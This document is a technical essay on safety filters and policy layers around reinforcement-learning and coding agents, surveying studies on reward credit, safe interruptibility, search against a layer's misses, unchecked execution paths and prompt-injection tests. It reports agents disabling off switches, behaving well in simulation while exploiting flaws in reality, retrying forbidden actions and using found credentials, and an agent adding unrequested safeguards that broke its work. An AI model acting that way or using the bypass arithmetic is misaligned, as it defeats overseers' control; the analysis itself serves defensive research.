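If the training program credits the reward to the proposal, proposing A and proposing B both lead to a reward of 4, so the agent has no reason to prefer B and may propose A half of the time, or always. This does no harm while the layer works. But if somebody removes the layer, an agent that proposes A will carry it out, and an agent that is still learning will soon discover that A earns 10.

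If the program credits the action carried out, it records the 4 under B and nothing under A, so the agent's estimate for A never changes and the agent doesn't learn that A is prohibited. An agent that starts with an estimate of zero settles on B. One that starts with an optimistic estimate of 10, a common way to encourage exploration, keeps proposing A because no result corrects the estimate.

This gets worse whenever the layer wrongly lets A through, because the program records a reward of 10 under A. The agent then values A at 10 and proposes it at every opportunity, even if the layer stops most attempts.

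*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that when a safety filter corrects a robot's movements, training should credit the action carried out rather than the one proposed. For example, if the filter changes a car's acceleration to braking, a record that pairs "accelerate" with the car's new position attributes the effect of braking to acceleration. The record is still accurate if the designer treats the layer as part of the environment, because proposing to accelerate then does slow the car. But it doesn't show what the car would do without the layer.

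Alshiekh and colleagues reward the agent for the action carried out and consider two ways to treat a proposed action that the shield replaced. If the proposal gets the same reward, the agent may well keep proposing unsafe actions. Punishing the proposal discourages unsafe actions but does not guarantee that the final strategy excludes them. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

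### How large must a penalty be?

The training program can break the tie between A and B by subtracting 1 from the agent's reward each time the layer replaces A. If the layer always replaces A, proposing A now earns 3, so the agent learns to propose B. The program has to assign the penalty to A, because assigning it to B, the action that took effect, would make B look worse every time the agent proposed A.

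Now let *m* be the layer's miss rate for A. When the agent proposes A, it earns 10 with probability *m* and 3 otherwise, so its average reward is

10*m* + 3(1 − *m*) = 3 + 7*m*.

Proposing B always earns 4, so B is the better choice only if 3 + 7*m* < 4, which means *m* is below 1/7, or about 14%. Without the penalty, proposing A would earn 4 + 6*m* on average, so even very rare misses would make A better.

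A larger penalty can make up for more misses. For a penalty *p*, the same calculation gives

*p* > 6*m*/(1 − *m*).

The penalty would have to exceed 1.23 at the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for overeager actions, and 14 at the 70% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found on deliberately ambiguous requests.

Such a large penalty also discourages legitimate work, because the layer blocks some permissible actions by mistake. Suppose a third action, C, is permitted and earns 5, but the layer sometimes mistakes it for A and replaces it with B. With a penalty of 1, the agent still does better with C than with B unless the layer blocks C more than half of the time. With a penalty of 15, it does better with B once the layer blocks C more than one time in 16. On the requests that Ji and colleagues used, the judge wrongly blocked actions far more often than that, so a penalty large enough to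 deter A there would also teach the agent to avoid C.

The threshold also applies to each way of carrying out A, not to their average. If the layer catches 95% of attempts overall but misses one unusual form of the command half the time, that form earns 6.5 on average with a penalty of 1, so training will favour it over B.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether penalties help. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit two regions of a grid without hitting the walls or another robot. The agent could submit either one action or a ranking of three for the shield to choose from, and the researchers tested versions with and without a penalty. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best route.

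Penalties have done better on robots that choose from a continuous range of speeds or forces. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies layers that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. It describes a problem called action aliasing, in which different unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and so earn the same reward. For example, if a trolley may move at no more than 2 metres per second, proposals of 3 and 30 both become 2, so the agent can't tell from the reward that 3 was nearly right.

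The usual remedy is to penalise the agent in proportion to the correction. At 0.1 for each metre per second of correction, the proposal of 3 receives a penalty of 0.1 and the proposal of 30 receives a penalty of 2.8, so the agent can tell which way to adjust. Markgraf and Althoff found in 2023 that agents trained with proportional penalties often did better than agents trained with fixed penalties or none, and a later experiment with real quadrotor drones supported this finding.

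Markgraf and colleagues also compare two places to put the correction during training. The agent has to learn from experience how its proposals turn out if the correction is part of the environment, but if it is part of the strategy, the program can calculate how a small change to the proposal would change the final action. Above the speed limit, a small change to the proposal has no effect on the final action, so the calculation gives the agent no direction in which to improve. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the correction was part of the strategy, but with a suitable remedy, this design matched or beat the other in a range of tasks.

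### When training through the layer still finds the best strategy

A designer who intends to keep the layer on may not need a penalty. In the example, an agent that always proposes A earns 4, the most any compliant agent can earn.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could lead to a state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding failure. It also assumes that training starts in a safe state and that the filter and the environment do not change over time. Under these assumptions, an agent trained through the filter never enters a failure state, even while it is learning. If its strategy achieves a reward within some small amount ε of the highest obtainable through the filter, that reward is also within ε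 of the highest obtainable by any strategy that never fails. In tests on simulated robots, there were no violations during training, and the trained agents performed as well as unfiltered ones or better.

The proof requires the same filter at deployment, because the strategy may contain any number of unsafe proposals that the filter corrects. It also requires a filter that is no stricter than safety requires. If the layer always replaces C with B, the agent can earn at most 4, although the usage policy would let it earn 5. Oh and colleagues therefore advise designers to train and deploy with the most permissive safe filter available.

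Alshiekh and colleagues prove a weaker result that also covers cautious shields. They treat the shield and the environment together as one new environment. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in this one, under two conditions:

- The agent must be able to observe the shield's state. In the water tank, for example, the permitted actions depend on when the valve last moved as well as on the water level. An agent that sees only the level would get different results from the same choice without being able to tell why.
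- If none of the actions the agent submits is safe, the shield must choose the substitute with probabilities that do not change over time.

A company that trains an agent behind a model judge will find it hard to meet these conditions. If the company rewrites the judge's instructions halfway through training, the judge may allow a proposal it used to refuse, and the agent has to relearn that proposal's value. The judge's decision may also depend on an old message that the agent can no longer see.

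Both results concern the strategy the agent eventually reaches, which can still include proposals that the layer has to correct, as long as this doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents unaware of a filter kept attempting unsafe actions, so the system alternated between the attempt and the correction. A designer who cares about the time lost to refused proposals has to account for that time in the reward.

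### Learning that interruptions do not affect

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to learn nothing from the layer's interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even in fine weather, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. A robot that expects interruptions to reduce its reward might also learn to disable its off switch.

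Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. The reward of zero then counts against shutting down, not against carrying boxes. Their formula for what the robot does is

θ*I* × (interruption strategy) + (1 − θ*I*) × (the agent's own strategy),

where *I* is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own strategy approaches the best one for a world in which nobody ever interrupts it again.

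Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-term reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action they update it:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*R* + γ*V* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *R* is the reward just received, α sets how fast the agent learns, γ sets how much it values later rewards, and *V* is an estimate of the next state's value. Q-learning sets *V* to the value of the best action in the next state. This value doesn't depend on whether somebody is about to interrupt, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible.

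Sarsa sets *V* to the value of the action actually taken next, which may be the interruption, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. In the example used in the proof, a Sarsa agent accepts a steady reward of 0.9 instead of 1 to stay out of the one state where it can be interrupted. A small change, called "Safe Sarsa", makes Sarsa safe too by setting *V* to the value of an action drawn from the agent's own strategy, even if somebody overrides that choice.

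The proofs require some interruptions to fail. If interruptions always stop an agent at the same point, it never learns what happens after that point, so θ has to stay below 1 during learning and approach 1 only in the limit. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, an interruption fails with probability 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a state. If each of the first 10,000 visits called for an interruption, about 200 of them would fail. The designer can scale this probability down but has to keep it above zero.

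Two hundred failures are acceptable in a simulation but not on a shared server. Each time an outer layer fails to interrupt the agent, it misses a violation. A sound layer never misses one, so it cannot meet the condition that some interruptions fail. In the example with A and B, such a layer leaves the agent's estimate for A at its starting value, whichever algorithm the agent uses.

### Agents that ignore the layer and agents that work around it

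Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis from interruptions to any change that a layer makes to an agent's actions. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, has the usual states, actions, rewards and rules for how actions change the state. It adds a function

*P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*),

the probability that action *a* takes effect in state *s* if the agent's strategy is π. In the example with A and B, this probability is 1 for B whatever the strategy. The function can depend on the whole strategy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation first or inspects the inside of its neural network. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the model to make clear that the agent observes the state when it decides, but not how the layer will modify its choice.

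An agent can avoid having its actions modified by the layer in two ways. It can steer towards states where the layer interferes less, for instance by hiding from a supervisor. It can also change what it presents to the layer at that moment, for instance by choosing an action that does not trigger a rule. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a filter that was itself a trained model.

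They compared four algorithms. Q-learning and "virtual Sarsa", which works like Safe Sarsa, ignore modifications. "Empirical Sarsa", which is ordinary Sarsa, accounts for future modifications but not for the modification of its current action. Evolution strategies try whole strategies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they respond to every effect of the layer.

In one experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. In the simulation, the agent earns 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 and 3 respectively. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its strategy in the simulation. If the strategy exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

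| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour attempted in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept attempting the exploit even though the supervisor always stopped them in reality. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where the supervisor did not intervene. Evolution strategies needed far more training, but learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. More generally, penalising an agent for the violations that a layer detects can teach it to conceal violations.

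None of the algorithms learned to complete the real task properly, which would have earned 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa fail in the most useful way, because their constant attempts at blocked actions show the supervisor that something is wrong with the reward. This holds only if the supervisor sees those attempts, so a layer that corrects actions silently should at least record each attempt.

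Ignoring modifications is a disadvantage when they are harmful and the agent ought to avoid them. In another test, a robot crossing a grid can pass over a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. In a test with an off switch, however, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two disabled it.

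A designer can get both cases right with Q-learning by choosing which action to credit. If the training program credits the action carried out, the agent ignores the modification, which suits the off switch. If it credits the action the agent proposed, the agent treats the modification as part of the environment and learns to avoid it, which suits the whisky. This works only if the modification depends on what the agent would do in its current state. It doesn't work for the supervisor who tests the strategy in a simulation, because that check depends on what the agent would do in other states.

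### Switching the shield off

A trained agent may still behave safely when a designer removes its shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested this in six grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, it must get through a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, or attempts at the task, and each episode could contain at most one violation.

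One group trained without a shield, and another trained with it throughout. The other two groups had a full shield for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then removed it at once for one group and, for the other, applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
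| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept throughout | 0 | 0 |

When the shield was removed suddenly, all the violations came in the last 4,000 training episodes, so the agents broke a rule in almost half of those episodes. They had never experienced the result of an unsafe action and had to learn about it after the shield was gone. Agents whose shield was removed gradually experienced a few bad results while it still prevented most of them, and they went on earning about as much as agents that kept it. Even the agents that lost the shield suddenly did better than those that never had one.

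Training with a shield helps partly because the agent's early attempts last longer. In the maze, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, which gave it a success to learn from. The shield helped little when the agent had to escape a faster robot, because it seldom restricted the agent's moves in a useful way.

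The rewards in this experiment mostly agreed with the usage policy. A trap or a collision cost the agent 1,000 points in some of the worlds and ended the attempt in another, so the agents still had a strong reason to behave safely once the shield was gone. Action A is different because it earns more than B when nothing blocks it. Gradual removal would let the agent discover this, so it would probably learn to choose A.

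### Language-model agents

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses methods that adjust the agent's strategy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to a high reward. The proofs about interruption do not cover these methods. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and Langlois and Everitt leave to later work a full analysis of REINFORCE, an early method of this kind.

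Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE in one small test. The agent chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the modification tended to carry out whichever option the agent was least likely to choose. Q-learning ignored the modification, always chose the best option and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst option, so that the modification would often pick the best, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE did not ignore the modification, but it did not learn to exploit it either. It divided its choices almost evenly between the two better options and averaged −0.54. Carr and colleagues' agents also used REINFORCE, so their results may be a better guide to language models than the proofs about Q-learning, although those agents acted in a grid world, which is very different from a command line.

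Credit is also harder to assign when an agent works through a long task and gets one reward at the end. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete the branches on the shared server and the policy layer refuses. The agent then asks the developer which branches she meant and finishes the job. In another run, the agent asks her first. Both runs end with a tidy repository and earn the same reward. If the training program credits every action in a successful run equally, it reinforces the attempted deletion as well as the question.

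A small penalty for each refusal would favour the run that asks first. It would also punish the agent for legitimate commands that the layer refused by mistake. To avoid this, the developers could have a person or a slower, more accurate judge review the refusals, and penalise the agent only for the correct ones. This review happens during training, so it does not delay users' work.

It is hard to guarantee that the same layer will stay in place after training for a product like Claude Code, because users can switch off the permission checks. An agent that had learned to rely on those checks would then carry out the prohibited actions it proposes, so training has to make it prefer permitted actions even when nothing blocks the prohibited ones.

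## Does the layer hold when the agent searches hard for a way to its goal?

An agent can exploit a layer's mistakes even if it was never trained with the layer in place. If it compares enough plans, the plan that best serves its goal may be one the layer wrongly allows. The risk depends on how many plans the agent considers, how many attempts it gets and whether the action passes through the layer.

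### The nearest unblocked strategy

When a layer blocks the usual command for deleting a branch, the agent may choose another command with the same effect. Such a command is called the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the permitted option most like the blocked one. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it discovers that heroin would make people happier. The programmers subtract 100 points for giving people heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They ban a list of drugs, and it starts looking for a new one. They forbid it to drug anyone by force, and it plans to pay others to do it, then to advertise heroin to volunteers.

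In each round *i*, the AI has a goal *U*<sub>i</sub>, and the option it ranks highest, *X*<sub>i</sub>, is one the programmers dislike. They add a penalty *P*<sub>i</sub> that excludes *X*<sub>i</sub>, and the AI settles on something acceptable, so a test straight after the patch would find nothing wrong. Later the AI becomes able to consider more options, and the option it now ranks highest is very similar to *X*<sub>i</sub> but just outside what *P*<sub>i</sub> covers.

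Arbital expects this pattern under three conditions:

- The agent chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some other way that favours a blocked option's neighbours for the same reason it favoured the option itself.
- The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, one can check every square and confirm that no other works like the centre.
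- Nobody can state exactly what counts as a good outcome. Chess has too many good moves to list, but its rules define a win, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches.

The article discusses penalties inside the agent's own goal, but its argument also applies to an outer layer, because the layer removes the agent's preferred option without changing the goal. The argument doesn't apply to the shielded water tank, where the shield's designers modelled every relevant state and action. An agent with a command line and a vague request comes much closer to meeting all three conditions.

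People behave similarly when a law bans a profitable practice and they switch to one that barely complies. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval war game, and it behaved the same way. The organisers changed the rules to remove one of its tactics, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole made it advantageous for damaged ships to sink themselves so that they wouldn't slow the fleet.

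A critic commenting on the article accepts the argument but thinks that building a system to maximise an explicit goal, subject to a list of exceptions, is hopeless for many reasons. He expects sensible developers to build something else. The reply is that the proposed alternatives will probably also end up maximising something over a rich set of options. Language-model agents do this to a degree. They try another command when the first fails, though they don't rank every possible one.

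### Can an agent learn what the restrictions are for?

Stuart Armstrong has suggested that an agent might learn the purpose behind a set of restrictions. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and, after that is banned too, a red one. Instead of adding bans forever, the owner could have the robot infer from them that it shouldn't break any vases. The robot has to generalise anyway, since even the ban on breaking white vases must apply in every room and every kind of light.

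Armstrong hopes that a varied enough set of restrictions would let an agent infer others very different from those it was given, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. He leaves open whether this is possible, and whether the agent might learn to manipulate people instead.

The idea works best when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples. "Never break a vase" is simpler than a list of colours. But if a person rewards an agent by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than "do what the person wants" and fits the rewards just as well.

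A policy layer creates the same ambiguity. An agent that has seen fifty refused deletions could conclude that it shouldn't delete other people's work, or only that it shouldn't propose deletions the layer would catch. The second rule fits the refusals better because it also accounts for the layer's mistakes. The agent would be more likely to learn the first rule, which is the intended one, if each refusal came with a reason or if it were also shown some actions that the layer allowed but a person later judged wrong.

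Arbital doubts that examples can cover enough cases. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it describes is extremely complicated, and the same may be true of "harmful". Language models have learned from text how people use such words, so Armstrong's idea looks more plausible for them with everyday rules. It is less reassuring for an agent capable enough to find options nobody has written about.

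### How search finds the layer's mistakes

Suppose a layer catches 99% of prohibited plans, its misses are independent, and the prohibited plans serve the goal better than any permitted one. If an agent's candidates include *n* prohibited plans, the chance that at least one survives the layer is

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the layer misses 1% of prohibited plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 9.6% when the agent considers 10 of them and 63% when it considers 100. An agent that ranks the surviving plans by goal value will pick a prohibited one whenever one gets through, so these are also its chances of ending up with a prohibited plan.

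Most of this risk comes from how the agent ranks its plans. If it had 10,000 candidate plans and 100 were prohibited, about one prohibited plan would get past the layer on average. An agent that chose at random among the remaining plans would pick that one only about once in 10,000 times.

A more accurate layer helps, but more search can cancel the improvement:

| Prohibited plans among the candidates | Layer catches 99% | Layer catches 99.9% | Layer catches 99.99% |
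|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A prohibited plan adds risk only if the agent ranks it above its best permitted plan. If a permitted plan outranks all but five of the hundred prohibited ones, the risk at a 99% catch rate falls from 63% to 4.9%. A layer that suggests a good permitted alternative can therefore make an agent safer without catching any more prohibited plans.

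The calculation also assumes that the agent knows the layer's verdict on every candidate. Usually the agent learns a verdict only by proposing a plan, and it proposes them one at a time, starting with its favourite, so the number of attempts limits the risk. With three attempts, the chance that a prohibited plan gets through is about 3%, however many plans the agent has thought of. If the agent can predict the verdicts, the number of attempts no longer limits the risk in this way, because the agent can do most of its searching before it proposes anything. It might learn to predict them from earlier refusals or from training with the layer in place.

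### How retries add up

If a layer misses a share *m* of prohibited actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that one of *k* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions. If each attempt independently has a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 43% over three attempts and 98% over twenty. Three and twenty are auto mode's limits on denials in a row and denials in one session.

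An agent's attempts are rarely independent. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests layers whose rules have proofs in the Lean proof assistant, found that agents often repeat a refused call unchanged. The small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. The average fell to 1.4 when the layer explained its refusals. Repeating the same call to a fixed rule adds no danger as long as the facts haven't changed.

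Errors can also be correlated when the agent varies its attempts. A judge might miss 80% of prohibited actions in the one fifth of tasks where the request is confusing, and 1.25% in the rest. Its average miss rate is still 17%. Across all tasks, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is only 23%, and for twenty attempts it is 38%, but in the confusing tasks at least one of three almost always gets through. An operator who knows only the average miss rate can't tell whether a judge errs at random or consistently fails on a certain kind of request.

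A second check is less useful when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Anthropic's paid testers caught only six of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16.

### Actions that no check sees

A miss rate measured on the actions that reach a layer doesn't count the actions that bypass it. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a request to a remote tool, a new process on the same machine or a job handed to a scheduler. They work out which paths cross each of seven kinds of check, from a gateway in front of remote tools to a monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Five paths cross no check outside the kernel, so adding more checks outside it doesn't help with them.

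Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 scripted actions while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. In one deployment, the agent software's own permission check and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked. A kernel monitor called ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. The two arrangements together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers did not run them together.

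The scripted actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the findings about the other 11 come from analysing the designs. No language model chose the actions, and the results don't show how often a real agent would take an unchecked path or whether the checks gave correct verdicts. A kernel monitor can detect file names and network addresses but not which tool call or user request an operation belongs to, so it has little basis for judging whether the operation is authorised.

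Gaps in coverage matter more when an agent searches for a way to its goal. Suppose it tries ten prohibited plans, and the layer has an independent 1% chance of missing each plan it checks. The chance that at least one plan gets through is 9.6% if the layer checks all ten, but 100% if one of them uses an unchecked path.

### Results on deliberate attacks

Attackers put optimisation pressure on the layer from outside by looking for inputs it misjudges. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's judge by adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the judge more information, such as whether a code repository was public.

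Apollo then tested the new version of the judge on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement was general, because Anthropic had used the shared attacks to make it. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the unseen attacks. If the judge had originally missed 12% of them too, the reported changes would have left it missing about 7.8%, with 6 points from the half of the original misses that remained and 1.8 points from new misses (2% of the 88% it had originally caught).

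Neither the 7% nor the 12% measures how often auto mode misses a dangerous action in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find its weaknesses and were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted. The judge missed a larger share of overeager actions in real sessions, perhaps because overeager actions look more like legitimate work than attacks do.

A test in which no attack succeeds may reveal little about the layer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The comparison is more useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer, a reduction of about 69%. The attacks had been optimised against an older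 Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) gives a layer credit only if the unprotected agent proposes something harmful. In its tests, an agent sends an invoice, opens a ticket or charges a payment, and the call times out, so the agent doesn't know whether the action took effect. Hostile text then recommends a harmful "repair", such as sending the invoice to a different address. None of the recent OpenAI and Claude models tested proposed an unauthorised action, with or without a layer, so the layers earned no credit.

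Such attacks can work, since an older open model sent the invoice to the attacker in both of its unprotected attack runs. None of the 108 attacks led to a harmful outcome, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.7% even if the attacks were independent, and they were not fully independent because they shared templates. The hostile text may also have kept some actions from being completed. Under two versions of the task wording, GPT-6 Luna finished 11 percentage points fewer of the interrupted actions when the text was malicious.

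### What agents do after a refusal in ordinary work

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent, run here on a DeepSeek model) in situations that tempted them to cross a boundary. In five of the 90 runs behind a gate with a fixed list of forbidden requests, agents attempted a forbidden request, and the gate blocked every attempt.

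Three of the five attempts followed a planted instruction, so they belong with the deliberate attacks. They came from 30 runs, and in six of those the gate removed the instruction before the agent could read it. The other 60 runs involved ordinary obstacles. In 30 of them, the approved service refused a request while an older, forbidden route would have worked. In the other 30, the agent's access token was invalid and a more powerful one was available. Agents attempted a forbidden request in two of these 60 runs. In one, the agent sent seven requests, and the gate denied them all. In all 30 runs where the service refused a request, the agent eventually stopped and reported the problem.

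OpenCode made all five attempts, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent. Dhuri can't say whether the model or the software around it was responsible for the attempts. Each combination of agent, task and instructions ran only once.

Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 4 of 30 runs with ordinary obstacles and 3 of 15 with planted instructions, and the service refused some of those requests. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the gated runs, because a scripting error gave all the runs without the gate a different instruction file from the one used with it. The gate's refusals also mentioned the gate, which may have changed what the agents did next.

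Retinraj also looked at retries. In 1,296 episodes, the original action was still pending when the agent took over. In six of them, the agent saw the pending status and proposed the same action again. The layer denied five of these proposals, and the service recognised the other as a duplicate. In all six episodes, the agent had retried too soon but didn't look for a way around the layer. It checked the status again and found that the original action had gone through.

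Agents are more persistent when an obstacle keeps them from finishing. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to repair software in deliberately broken environments, for example ones with read-only source files. In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to recognise this. Yet in 33.5% of the runs, the agent continued until it had used all 80 steps, although the evidence was usually complete after seven or eight.

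Some agents also attempted unauthorised actions, such as reading protected credentials or weakening the tests. When agents had no tool for asking a person for help, 3.89% of runs included such a request after the evidence was complete, and the researchers detected no unsafe requests before that point. The obstacles were faults in the environment rather than refusals with a stated reason, so an agent might respond differently to a policy layer.

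Chen and colleagues attribute this persistence to training that rewards finished tasks. They link it to recent incidents in which agents reached beyond their deployment environment, most prominently the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their experiment measures the persistence but doesn't test whether training causes it, because it does not vary the training.

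### Shorter lists, fewer attempts and less search

Arbital recommends allowing an AI only a narrow set of approved strategies, rather than allowing everything except a list of banned ones. This blocks plans that nobody foresaw by default. A prohibited plan can then get through only if an entry on the approved list is too broad, such as permission to run any Python script.

Narrow lists also block legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests models that read a task and predict which permissions it needs. A small model trained for the purpose withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but the unneeded permissions it granted posed more risk.

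Many rules can't be written as a list. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files with the product's built-in permission controls. The controls could enforce an estimated 16.6% of the rules, according to an automatic classifier. The real share is probably lower, because only 35% of the classifier's matches agreed with human labels. A permission rule can ban a command or a file name, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file contains.

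Limiting retries works well when the agent has to submit a plan to learn whether the layer will allow it. Under the independence assumption, cutting the limit from twenty attempts to three reduces the chance that the layer misses at least one from 98% to 43% at auto mode's rate, and from 18% to 3% for a layer that catches 99%. The lower limit should block little legitimate work if the layer explains its refusals, since the agents that Sun and colleagues studied usually needed only one more revision. A per-session limit resets when the same task continues in a new session, so attempts should be counted per task.

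An agent can also search less, accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. It then no longer favours the prohibited plans that the layer misses. Say 1,000 plans are good enough and 100 of them are prohibited. A layer that catches 99% of the prohibited plans leaves about one of them, along with the 900 permitted plans, so an agent that picks at random chooses a prohibited plan about 0.1% of the time. The plan it picks may be slower or clumsier than the best permitted one.

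Giving an agent an acceptable way to stop has a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a person, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unauthorised request after the evidence was complete fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool barely helped Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. It also led a few agents to give up on temporary faults that a retry would have fixed.

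Agents can also stop too soon. Retinraj's tests asked for exactly one invoice, ticket or payment. When an action timed out and had never happened, the models should have sent it again, but under the original wording they did this correctly in only 39 of 576 episodes. When the instructions explained that "exactly one" meant one final result, not one attempt, and described how to recover, the models succeeded in all 576. A clear rule can therefore keep agents from giving up needlessly without encouraging them to retry recklessly.

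### Agents that accept the restriction

The layer has less to catch if the agent itself avoids prohibited plans. If the agent discards 90 of 100 prohibited plans before proposing anything, and the layer catches 99% of the rest, the chance that at least one gets past the layer falls from 63% to 9.6%. This assumes the agent and the layer make independent mistakes. If both misread "clean up" in the same way, the plans the agent fails to discard are the ones the layer is most likely to miss, and the risk can stay close to 63%.

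Written instructions are the easiest way to get an agent to accept a restriction. In all five runs without a rules file in Dhuri's study, OpenCode used an access token it had found. When a rules file forbade OpenCode to use credentials it had not received for the task, the token did not reach the service in any of five runs, though the gate was still needed to block one attempt. Five runs are too few to establish the rules file's effect.

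Instructions can also make an agent too strict. The same file required safeguards against repeated requests, and Codex added them where the task didn't specify them. Its score on the study's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

Whether an agent accepts restrictions also depends on the model. Claude Code and Codex made no forbidden requests in their 60 runs behind the gate, and the Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test resisted nearly every attack without auto mode. A designer who adds a layer to such an agent should measure how often the layer misses the prohibited plans the agent still proposes. A miss rate from a general set of attacks may be too optimistic, because the set includes many plans the agent would never propose.
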